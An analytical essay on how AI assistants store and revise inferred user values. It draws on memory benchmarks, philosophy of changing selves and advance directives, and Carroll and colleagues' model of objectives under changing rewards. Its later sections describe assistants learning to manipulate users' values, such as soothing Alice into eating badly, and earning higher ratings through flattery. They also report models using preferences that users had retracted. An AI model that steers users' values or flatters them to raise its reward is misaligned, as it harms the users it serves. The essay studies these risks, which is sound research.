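Many memory systems deal with change by overwriting the old entry. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, object that this erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has only withdrawn. If the system never overwrites anything, contradictory entries pile up with nothing to mark which is current. Their own system uses a language model to write each belief about the user as a record with four fields. Nadia's might look like this:

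| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Puts her career ahead of her free time |
| Evidence | Chose work in 16 of 20 conflicts in last year's calendar |
| Scope | Evenings when work conflicts with free time |
| Status | Active |

The status can also be "superseded", when a later preference has replaced this one, or "retracted", when the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. Lu and colleagues note that a retraction limits how the assistant may use a claim but doesn't necessarily make the claim false. Retraction would suit Nadia if she agreed with the inference but didn't want her employer's software to rely on it.

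If the assistant instead replaces the whole entry with "puts free time first", it can still plan next week. But it loses the record of its original claim and the evidence for it, which it would need to find out later whether it misread her. It can't check whether those sixteen evenings were paid overtime, or which other conclusions came from the same calendar and may share the same fault. *PACMI* (2026) also argues for keeping outdated memories, since they may still be valid as historical records when they no longer support current decisions.

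The three statuses do not fully cover Nadia's case. Lu and colleagues distinguish a correction, which changes what the assistant believes happened, from a preference update, which changes what the user wants now, but none of their statuses means "this was never true". If the assistant misread Nadia, "superseded" would wrongly imply that the claim was once true, and "retracted" would leave open whether it ever was. The scheme needs one more status for a mistaken claim and another for a claim that Nadia disputes for reasons the assistant doesn't yet know.

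The label also has to affect what the assistant does. Lu and colleagues wrote ten test cases for each status and tested two language models that were given the records. Both models answered nine of the ten superseded cases correctly. When the user had retracted a preference, one model answered one of the ten cases correctly and the other answered two, although the records marked every retraction. Ten cases is a small sample, but the results show that a model can use a preference despite a clear instruction not to.

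On a larger benchmark, records with all four fields improved accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points over plain notes. This comparison measures how well a system answers the current question, not whether it can later explain why an old answer was wrong, so it misses much of the records' possible value to Nadia's assistant.

Storing both the old and the new preference doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems on preferences that users had updated. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both versions in 98.6% of cases, yet the small language model that used them answered about 24% of those cases correctly. With another system, Mem0, the same model was right 53% of the time when it was given only the new preference and 26% when it was given both. A stronger model answered 73% of all the update questions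 correctly with A-Mem, so some of the errors come from the model rather than the memory system.

Xiang and colleagues also tried asking the stronger model "Are you sure?" after it had answered. Average performance fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how the model got its memories. Nadia's objection is more informative because it identifies the conclusion she rejects. But if she challenges an assistant without explaining why, it may give a worse answer instead of rechecking its evidence.

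### Out of date, or only out of use

A memory can stop being useful without becoming false. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory unsafe to rely on without openly contradicting it. In one, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg.

Each scenario comes with three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that it does, by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day. The third simply asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when the question contained it, and they had trouble recognising that a change in one part of a person's life affected the information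 they had stored about another part.

But the broken leg changes what this person can do, not what he enjoys. If the assistant deletes "enjoys cycling to work", it will be wrong again once the leg heals. Nadia's locked office was a similar case. A system could do very well on these scenarios and still be unable to tell new circumstances from new values.

### A test of the diagnosis itself

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Nadia's situation because it infers preferences from behaviour. It uses more than a million social media events, such as likes, long views and skipped posts, for 200 users. A long-term preference enters a user's profile only if its score reaches 20 on explicit evidence, where each supporting like or comment counts for one point, or 50 on implicit evidence, where each long view counts for half a point.

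Jiang and colleagues treat an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change in preference. This leaves out the possibility that the first inference was wrong and the contradictions reveal the error. Nobody can ask the users which it was, because each one is a composite drawn from the pooled records of about ten real people with similar interests. An apparent change could also come from mixing the records of people who like different things.

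In HorizonBench, STALE and the update questions of MemSyco-Bench, the old information is by design correct until something later replaces it, so none of them tests whether a system can distinguish a change of values from a misreading. Questions about what the user wants now could not test this, because the right answer is the same in both cases. If Nadia puts her free time first today, a system that always trusts the newest evidence will answer correctly whether she changed or the assistant misread her.

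A proper test would need a record of what each person valued at both dates, and an inferred value that is sometimes wrong. The program behind HorizonBench already keeps this record. It could be extended with a simulated assistant that draws conclusions from the first three months, and with some simulated users who work late only for the overtime pay. The assistant's mistakes should come from realistic causes, such as not knowing about the pay. If some correct conclusions were changed at random instead, a system could detect the mistakes without learning how misreadings happen.

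The cases should come in matched pairs. Two users might both choose work over free time in 16 of 20 conflicts, then in only 3 of the next 10, and reject "career first" in the same words. One was ambitious and has changed, while the other always preferred her free time but had a run of deadlines that is now over. Their histories would differ only in other details, such as a complaint about the deadlines or an application for promotion. The system would have to identify what each user valued last year and which other conclusions from that period now need rechecking.

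In some pairs, the histories should contain no such details, so that the right response is to be unsure. To reward this, the test could ask for a probability of value change, $p$, and score it by

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the person's values changed and 0 if the assistant misread her, and a lower score is better. If half of the users in these pairs changed, a system that always answers 50% gets 0.25 on average. One that is always certain of a change gets 0.5.

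A system that scores perfectly on simulated users might still misread real people. The designers decide how the simulated users' values lead to their choices, and the system might have learned only that choice model. Nobody knows the choice model of real people, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

Researchers could test real people by combining two existing designs. Yun and colleagues compared inferred values with people's own answers, but only once. Li and colleagues asked people to rate their preferences repeatedly, but didn't have a system infer those preferences. A new study could ask people about their values and have a system infer the same values from their chats at that time, then ask again a year later and show them the old inference. A difference between the inference and the first answers would suggest a misreading, while a difference between the two sets of answers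 would suggest a change. The researchers would also need to repeat each survey after a few days to see how much people's answers vary on their own.

Such a study would have to be large. Only about 82 of the 470 events in the 13-week study counted as changing someone's preferences, and some of those may be noise. Lasting values probably change less often than everyday preferences.

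## Whether earlier or later values have more authority

Suppose the assistant has established that Nadia put her career first last year and now puts her free time first. For most tasks, such as planning her week, it can use her current values, because a plan that suits last year's ambitions is no use to her. The choice is harder when she left instructions based on her earlier values. Say that last spring she enrolled on a two-year evening course in management and told the assistant, "I'll want to quit when it gets hard. Don't let me." Now she asks it to cancel her place.

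The assistant can't determine which instruction to follow just by gathering more evidence about what she valued at each date. It also needs a view about whether a value that someone has given up should still affect what happens to that person.

### Past desires

The simplest view is that only present values count, and many past desires seem to lapse by themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. A person may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit thinks this condition is natural when we want something because we expect to enjoy it, since getting it after the desire has gone would give us no satisfaction. If Nadia kept a Thursday free for a concert and has since stopped liking the band, the assistant can disregard the concert.

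Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. He strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows the feeling won't last and they will never meet again. In a longer example, for fifty years he most wants Venice to be saved and to help save it, so he pays regularly into a fund. He wants both even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over, and he does stop caring. Does he still have a reason to pay?

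Parfit uses the example against the theory that a rational person should do whatever best fulfils his desires over his whole life, giving no desire extra weight because of when he has it. Using invented numbers, suppose that a desire counts for its strength multiplied by the years it lasts. His desire about Venice has a strength of 9 and lasts 50 years, so it counts for 450. His new passion has a strength of 10, but he has only five years left to live, so it counts for 50. The theory then implies that it would be irrational for him to stop paying, although he no longer cares about Venice and never will again.

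From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, whatever he might come to want later. On the same theory, he still has a strong reason to write poems, a conclusion he expects most people to find hard to believe. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. People can care strongly about only a few things, and their concern can move from one good thing to another without any change of opinion. If Nadia still thinks a career is a fine thing to pursue but no longer feels drawn to it, she is in the same position as Parfit.

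These examples make it plausible that a desire someone no longer has gives no reason for action, but they don't prove it. Parfit's opponent can either accept that the poet should write or admit that the date of a desire matters, in which case he has to explain why future desires should still count in full. Steven Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.

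Parfit's argument is stronger for values that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. To weigh his present and future values equally, the young man would have to treat what he now thinks worthless as just as good a reason as what he thinks worthwhile. Nadia faces the same problem with her past values if she now believes she was wrong to care so much about promotion.

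Nadia was just as sure of herself last year, so perhaps she should be less confident in her current values. Parfit replies that if last year's Nadia deserves an equal say because she is equally likely to be right, so does every other sensible person, including a colleague who thinks that everyone should go home at four.

A person can also believe she has changed for the worse. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected work. Someone who sees her change this way still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares less. So if Nadia says, "I've got lazy and I hate it," the assistant shouldn't conclude that her present values favour leaving the course.

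The present-values view can still support opposite choices at different times, which is awkward for anything that serves a person over several years. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a man who prizes hard work and resents the thought that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He might save less so that his older self can't afford to. If only present values count, he may do this, and when he is older he may undo whatever he can. The view likewise supports both Nadia's attempt last spring to make the course binding and her attempt now to leave it. To get a single answer, one has to ask whether she had the right last spring to bind her later self.

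### The nobleman's promise

Parfit tells a story about a man who tries to bind his future self. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can agree to revoke. Then he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

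Usually a person can release others from promises that they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions involve clouded judgement. Somebody who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can go on refusing when he begs, because he is begging out of addiction. But in Parfit's story nothing clouds the husband's judgement, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else.

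Parfit's theory of persons gives the wife a way to defend this view. He argues that the link between a person at one time and the same person at another is mostly psychological connectedness, which includes memories, intentions and character. Connectedness comes in degrees, and where it is weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife can therefore say that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he is no longer there to release her, much as a dead friend can't release someone who promised to look after his children.

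Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the story is inconsistent with Parfit's own theory. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one gave away another self's inheritance, and on Parfit's principles one self can't commit another. The wife is also about twenty years older and may no longer be the self who promised. If both have changed only in part, the husband still has many of his old memories and traits, and so has some right to release her from her promise. Beck adds that if her young husband really is gone, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

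The point about the inheritance weakens the earlier self's claim the most. The wife's loyalty makes sense as a feeling, and perhaps as a duty of hers, but it doesn't follow that the young man was entitled to decide what a man of fifty does with his land. If he had promised the peasants the land and they had planned their lives around it, he would owe it to them in middle age because of their claim, not because his younger self had wanted it.

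For Nadia's course, this suggests that the assistant should ask what gave her instruction its force. If she tries to cancel at midnight after a twelve-hour day, it has good reason to wait until morning, because she predicted this. If a colleague gave up a place so that she could have one, the assistant should remind her of that. But if she has thought about it for a month and nobody else is relying on her, "Don't let me" has little force left. The assistant also lacks the wife's reason for hesitating, since it never loved the earlier Nadia.

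### Giving each self a weight

One could also refuse to choose between the selves and count them all. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a kind of group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the group. She uses her own current beliefs about what is likely to happen, but for the value of each outcome she takes a weighted average over the selves. Leaving out uncertainty, the formula is:

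$$U(a) = \alpha_{\text{past}}\, U_{\text{past}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{now}}\, U_{\text{now}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{future}}\, U_{\text{future}}(a)$$

$U_{\text{past}}(a)$ is how good option $a$ is by the past self's values, and likewise for the others. Each $\alpha$ (alpha) is the weight of one self, and the weights add up to one. Suppose Nadia's selves rate the two options like this:

| | Weight | Finish the course | Leave the course |
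|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia last year | 0.1 | 9 | 3 |
| Nadia now | 0.6 | 4 | 7 |
| Nadia in two years, as she expects | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 4.8 | 6.3 |

She should leave, but if last year's Nadia has a weight above 0.28 and the other two weights keep the same ratio to each other, she should stay. The future scores can matter as much as the weights. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Anne is choosing between settling down with a child and continuing to travel. With the same weights, travelling scores 1.6 and settling down scores 1.4. If there is an even chance that her future self will love settling down much more than she had assumed, settling down scores 1.85 and wins.

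The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew responds with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to help educate her. Roshni knows that her grandmother hoped she would go to university, and it would not seem irrational for her to let that tip a close decision. Pettigrew thinks our own past selves can be in the grandmother's position. His character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and to study so that she would have other skills to live on. Two weeks ago she lost the desire to be a musician, and now she wants to study physics. Her past self's sacrifices earned her the university place, but that past self would have been distraught at her using it for physics.

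Pettigrew draws his Beneficiary Principle from such cases. He holds that a present self that has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by its past selves ought to give their preferences some weight, and more weight if they gave up more. Nadia's late evenings last year, for example, may have earned her the seniority that now lets her leave at five.

It is unclear, though, whether those evenings were a sacrifice. Pettigrew says that someone who expects to come out ahead is making an investment, which doesn't create the obligation that a sacrifice does. This rule is meant to stop people from using favours to put others in their debt. Nadia stayed late because she expected to be promoted. If she is one person over time, that was an investment. It was a sacrifice only if we already think of last year's Nadia as a separate self who would never collect the reward, and many people don't.

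Pettigrew also discusses an objection from Robert Nozick, who denied that you can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies, in part, that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. So even if Nadia owes something to her past self, the assistant is not entitled to enforce that obligation by refusing to cancel the course.

The weights are the weakest part of the proposal. Pettigrew finds few constraints on them, and says that those he does find are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. He suggests giving more weight to past selves that are closely connected to the present one through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values. But weighting by shared values gives less weight to a past self whose values have since been reversed. Where the selves disagree most, it therefore pushes the result back towards the view that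 only present values count.

Strohmaier and Messerli worry that the weights won't be definite enough to guide a choice, and that using moral considerations to set them goes beyond what a theory of rational choice normally covers. They also point out that people remember their past values badly. If Nadia's memory drifts towards her present values, she might recall last year's 9 as a 6, and her past values would lose most of their influence because she misremembered them. A dated record would help, but the assistant would still have to assume that a 9 meant the same thing last year as it does today.

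The proposal is for people deciding about their own lives, who may set the weights as they like. If an assistant sets them for Nadia, it can reverse the decision by changing one number from 0.27 to 0.29, and it has no fact about her that shows which number is right. It would do better to show her what she wanted and gave up last year, and let her decide how much that should count.

### Advance directives in dementia

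Nadia can hear the case for her earlier values and answer it. A patient with severe dementia may be unable to do either. Many people write an advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. If a patient's directive refuses treatment but she now seems to be enjoying her life, her doctors have to decide whether to follow her earlier wishes or her present ones.

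The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a patient, Margo, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had written about her. She had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture again and again, opened her mystery novels at random pages, and was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

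Dworkin thinks the document should prevail. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests. But she also keeps her critical interests even though she can no longer think about them, just as a person still has an interest in her children's future while she is asleep. Dworkin also holds that we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values, and not only because they usually know what is good for them. Margo can no longer choose in that way, so the document she signed is her last decision that expressed her values as a whole.

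Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, sides with the patient as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) she doubts that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposes. People also sign directives with little idea of what dementia will be like. A competent patient can learn more about her illness and change her instructions, but Margo can't change hers. Dresser thinks the state may protect a patient who clearly benefits from living, regardless of any earlier directive. She has also used Parfit's theory to ask why an earlier self with so little connection to the patient should decide whether the patient lives.

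The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that Margo has experiences and desires but no longer values anything. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that valuing doesn't require a view of one's life as a whole. On her account, a person values something, rather than merely wanting it, if she thinks it would be a mistake or a loss to stop caring about it, and if her sense of her own worth depends on how well she lives up to it. Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient, looked down on the games at his day centre as "filler", but was proud of the psychologist's research project he was taking part in because he thought it mattered. He couldn't have planned a project himself. Jaworska thinks carers should help such a patient act on the values he still has, much as one might help someone who knows where he wants to go but can't read the map.

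Jaworska's distinction seems the most useful of these because it makes the answer depend on something carers can look for. If Margo only enjoys her sandwiches, the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser remains. But if she takes pride in her painting and would be ashamed to do it badly, she has present values, and the document is no longer the most recent evidence of what she cares about.

None of this gives much support to the values Nadia held last year. Dworkin gives the earlier decision authority because the later patient can no longer make that kind of decision. A healthy person who changes her mind can replace her directive, and Dworkin would expect her doctors to follow the new one. Nadia is able to reconsider her career, and has done so.

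### How stable are end-of-life wishes?

An earlier decision is also a safer guide if people seldom change such decisions. Auriemma and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 articles with enough data to calculate how many preferences stayed the same when researchers asked again. In 17 of those articles, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness, and among people who had already done some planning than among those who hadn't. People also changed refusals of treatment less often than requests for it.

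If 75% of these preferences stay the same, a quarter of the answers on file no longer match what the person would say today. Some of that mismatch is probably noise, and some of it is temporary. *Context Changes Choices* (Ditto et al., 2006) reports that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay than they had before it, and that their wishes later returned to roughly where they had been. A directive written in the week after discharge might therefore record a temporary drop in how much treatment the person wants.

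The people in these studies could still answer questions, so the results can't show what someone like Margo would say if she could understand her old form. They do support asking people again every year or two while they can still reply. A directive that someone has confirmed five times, at home as well as in hospital, is much harder to dismiss as a passing mood. Similarly, if Nadia had repeated "Don't let me quit" each month and meant it, the assistant would have better reason to make her wait overnight before deciding, though still not enough reason to refuse her.

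### Does it matter how she changed?

Two people can end up with the same new value, one after long thought and the other under a threat, and we naturally trust the first change more. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only present values count, he should call one, and many people find this hard to accept. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed, and that he is tempted to act against them because he is terrified.

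Brenda, also an atheist, visits the Vatican, returns day after day to see Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Hardly anyone would object. The difference is that Brenda has really changed, whereas Bill's atheism may be a present value that he is too frightened to act on. Our reluctance in his case may therefore have nothing to do with the authority of past values.

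This explanation is easy to overuse, because anyone who dislikes a friend's new values can call them fear, exhaustion or a phase. Bill has only minutes to test it, but Nadia has months. If she still wants her evenings free after a holiday and a good night's sleep, tiredness is a poor explanation.

Illness doesn't disqualify a value either. If a heart attack leads Nadia to care more about her evenings, she may have learned something about how she wants to spend a limited life. If she is severely depressed and nothing seems worth doing, the assistant should be slower to cancel things she can't easily get back, because the depression may be distorting her view of them and may lift. The value's authority depends on whether she can still weigh reasons and whether she would keep the value once the illness had passed.

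Pressure can also lead people to approve of it. Pettigrew credits Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein with noticing this about nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. A nudge is often judged by whether the people it steered approve of it afterwards. But if it led them into an experience that changed their values, they may approve only because of that change. Suppose Nadia's employer had wanted cheaper, less ambitious staff, and had spent a year praising people who "know their limits". Her contentment now wouldn't show that the employer had treated her fairly.

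Even so, the new value may be hers by now. If she has left the firm, knows what it was doing and still prefers free evenings, the assistant seems to have little reason to discount that preference because of its cause. Her old ambition had causes too, perhaps parents who praised her only when she came top of the class. If the assistant investigates the origins of her new values but not her old ones, it favours the old ones from the start.

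Asking Nadia which values she would like to have doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer can change too. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss Edna Ullmann-Margalit's proposal that a person facing such a choice should follow her higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. This helps when an addict wants a drug and wishes he didn't. But last year Nadia wanted to be someone who wants promotion, and this year she doesn't, so her higher-order preferences conflict just as her values do.

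### A value that nobody held

Every argument for the authority of earlier values depends on the person having once held them. Parfit's lover of Venice cared about the city for fifty years, the nobleman was a socialist, and Blandine practised when she could have been with her friends. If the assistant misread Nadia, she never put her career first, so no earlier self made sacrifices for that value or would be let down if the assistant ignored it. The inferred value therefore has no authority, however much weight one gives to the past.

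An assistant that makes this mistake includes in the weighted average a version of the person who never existed. If last year's Nadia has a weight of 0.3 and the other two divide the rest as before, the scores in the table favor finishing the course narrowly, by 5.7 to 5.6. But suppose she had worked late only to pay the rent and had enrolled because her manager insisted, so that the true scores for last year were 4 for finishing and 8 for leaving. Leaving then wins by 7.1 to 4.2, and the assistant would have kept her on the course because of values she never held.

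Misreadings are a serious problem in medicine too. When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative what she would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, pooled 16 studies that compared guesses by relatives and other surrogates with patients' own answers, and found that the guesses were right 68% of the time. If a daughter wrongly believes that her mother would have refused antibiotics, withholding them doesn't honour the mother's earlier values.

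If past values have any authority, what Nadia actually valued last year still has it, even if the assistant misread it. If she worked late for the rent, she may have put the overtime pay into savings and gone without holidays to do it. An assistant that corrects "career" to "financial security" might then have a reason to mention those savings before she spends them. It would miss that reason if it only deleted "career".

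The opposite mistake can do more harm. Suppose an assistant has a person's instructions about her medical care, and later, when she is confused, she says they were never what she wanted. If the assistant concludes that it misread her, it treats her earlier decision as though she never made it, and doesn't consider Dworkin's and Dresser's arguments about whether that decision should still apply. She may also no longer be able to correct the mistake.

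## What a system should optimise when its user's values change

A person who weighs her earlier values against her later ones usually takes the change as given, but an AI assistant can also cause that change. If developers train an assistant to leave people satisfied, it may learn that some values are easier to satisfy than others and steer people towards those. The assistant's objective therefore has to specify whose evaluations count and which changes in values the assistant may cause.

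Carroll and colleagues start with an imaginary user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In a more troubling version, the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She eats badly and is truly content, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

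### A decision problem in which the scoring changes

Researchers usually model an AI system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The system has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy is the one that earns the most total reward on average. An ordinary MDP has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP:

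$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the assistant can take. Each $\theta$ (theta) in the set $\Theta$ is one way the person might evaluate things. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the reward she would assign, while in $\theta$, to an action $a$ that takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the joint probability of the next state $s'$ and her next way of evaluating things, $\theta'$. This probability depends on $a$, so the assistant's actions can change how she evaluates them.

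Any $\theta$ can score the whole history, including the steps at which she was in a different one. Alice can judge today what she ate last month. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $H$ steps when $\theta$ scores all of them. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every $\theta$ that she could reach, so that each policy loses to some other by at least one of them:

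$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ there are a } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and a } \pi' \text{ with } EU_\theta(\pi') > EU_\theta(\pi)$$

Alice's case is ambiguous because under one set of values she would want the assistant to refuse throughout, and under the other she would want it to order throughout. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state doesn't resolve this, because one still has to decide which $\theta$ to use to score each step.

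We can't make that decision from the mathematics either, as two of Carroll and colleagues' examples show. In one, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates being left alone at 10 and seeing them at −100. As a believer, he would rate being left alone at −100 and seeing them at 100. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, into a workout that will leave her energised and glad of the nudge. Her ratings are the same as Bob's. Most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would forgive the trainer, but a rule based only on these ratings has to treat both cases alike.

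$\theta$ covers more than Alice's values. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state and include beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action. If Alice asks for fast food because her doctor has told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, $\theta$ has changed, though she cares about her health as much as ever. Carroll and colleagues think that changes of belief shouldn't generally count as changes in the reward function, and neither should being full after breakfast. But they leave it to the available learning techniques to separate such changes from changes in the reward function.

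They also informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best such technique would output for her at the time. So $\theta$ can seem to change because the technique misread her on one of the two dates. They acknowledge this, and expect a lasting gap between what systems learn and any true reward function a person may have, which will at least look like change. An assistant can therefore use their model to decide what to do about changing evaluations, but not to determine whether Nadia's values changed.

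### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and work out what each would lead an assistant to do in several small examples. In one, adapted from Parfit's account of his own youthful ambition, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he will dislike it, and if the assistant then stops encouraging him, he will give it up and want to be a poet again.

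They don't take Alice through all eight, but a toy version with invented numbers can. Suppose the assistant plans for ten weeks. Each week it can refuse fast food, do nothing, or order it. If nobody interferes, Alice puts her health first for six weeks and then changes her mind. When the assistant orders, it can also soothe her worries, which changes her mind by the following week, permanently. She scores each week like this:

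| | Refuse | Do nothing | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice while health comes first | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Alice after she changes her mind | −3 | 0 | 5 |

The results for Derek below are Carroll and colleagues' own, and those for Alice follow from the toy numbers.

| Objective | Whose evaluation scores step $t$ | Alice's assistant | Derek's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step, $\theta_t$ | Soothes her in week 1 and orders every week | Leaves him alone |
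| Final reward | The person at the end, $\theta_H$ | Orders every week from the start | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, $\theta_0$ | Refuses every week | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person she would have been at that step without the assistant | Refuses for six weeks, then orders | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there |
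| Constrained real-time reward | $\theta_t$, but the assistant may not alter how $\theta$ develops | Refuses for six weeks, then orders | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | $\theta_t$, looking only one step ahead | Refuses for six weeks, then orders | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One $\theta^*$ that the designers consider correct | Always refuses or always orders, depending on $\theta^*$ | Pushes him or leaves him alone, depending on $\theta^*$ |
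| ParetoUD | Every reachable $\theta$, and none may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | Does nothing | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward favours soothing Alice in week 1, even though it sounds fair to have each Alice judge the weeks she lives through. Soothing her scores -6 in week 1 and 5 in each of the remaining nine weeks, for a total of 39, while letting her change in her own time scores 32. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over long periods optimise something close to this objective. It can even favour an action that the person never prefers. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before her values change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. An assistant that maximises real-time reward keeps influencing her, because that earns 20 a step once she has changed, while leaving her unchanged earns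 5.

Shortening the planning horizon can stop the assistant from soothing Alice, but only if the horizon is short enough. Over three weeks, soothing her earns 4 and refusing earns 6, so the assistant refuses. Over four weeks, soothing earns 9 and refusing earns 8, so the assistant soothes her. A short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but later loses the reader's trust, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

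Under final reward, the assistant can ignore all of the user's selves except the last. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so flattery and a confident tone can raise the rating. In Derek's stranger case, the assistant makes him live as a poet, then stops at the last moment so that his ambition returns, and he looks back with approval on a life he disliked while living it.

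Initial reward is the objective that matters most for Nadia. Carroll and colleagues roughly class inverse reinforcement learning under this objective, provided that giving the evidence doesn't change the person. Nadia's assistant learned a reward function from last year's calendar, and if it keeps planning by that function, it is optimising initial reward. Optimising initial reward can change a person even though the assistant gains nothing by manipulating what they will want later. It changes Derek because the life his first self wants turns him into someone who hates it, and his new self then gets −10 at every step, indefinitely. Alice's assistant makes a milder version of the same mistake when it refuses her for four weeks after she has changed her mind.

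The assistant could instead make a new plan at every step, starting from the person's current $\theta$. This works well for Alice in the toy model. The assistant refuses for six weeks and then orders, and it never has a reason to soothe her. But it pushes Derek into poetry, releases him when he hates it, and pushes him again as soon as he recovers the ambition. If Bob has already become a believer, asking him again only confirms that he wants more conspiracy theories.

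Natural-shifts, constrained real-time and myopic reward all lead to that plan for Alice, which looks like what a sensible friend might do. For Derek, they lead to different plans. He would stay ambitious if left alone, so an assistant that uses natural-shifts reward serves the ambition and makes him miserable. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding all influence, but that also rules out a good tutor or therapist. It wouldn't let the assistant help Alice keep her resolution beyond the sixth week, although she asked for that help. Both objectives also require the assistant to know how she would have developed without it.

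ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence as long as no version of the person loses by it. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. It fails for Alice because her first self would accept a mixed plan only with at least three refusals for every order, and her later self only with fewer than two. The assistant therefore does nothing for ten weeks.

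Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose values change without having a theory of how to do it. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. The examples are also tiny, and Carroll and colleagues say that readers may disagree about which results count as undesirable. Still, the failures have ordinary causes, such as an ambition that would make someone unhappy, so they are hard to dismiss as artefacts of the model.

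### Limits on influence

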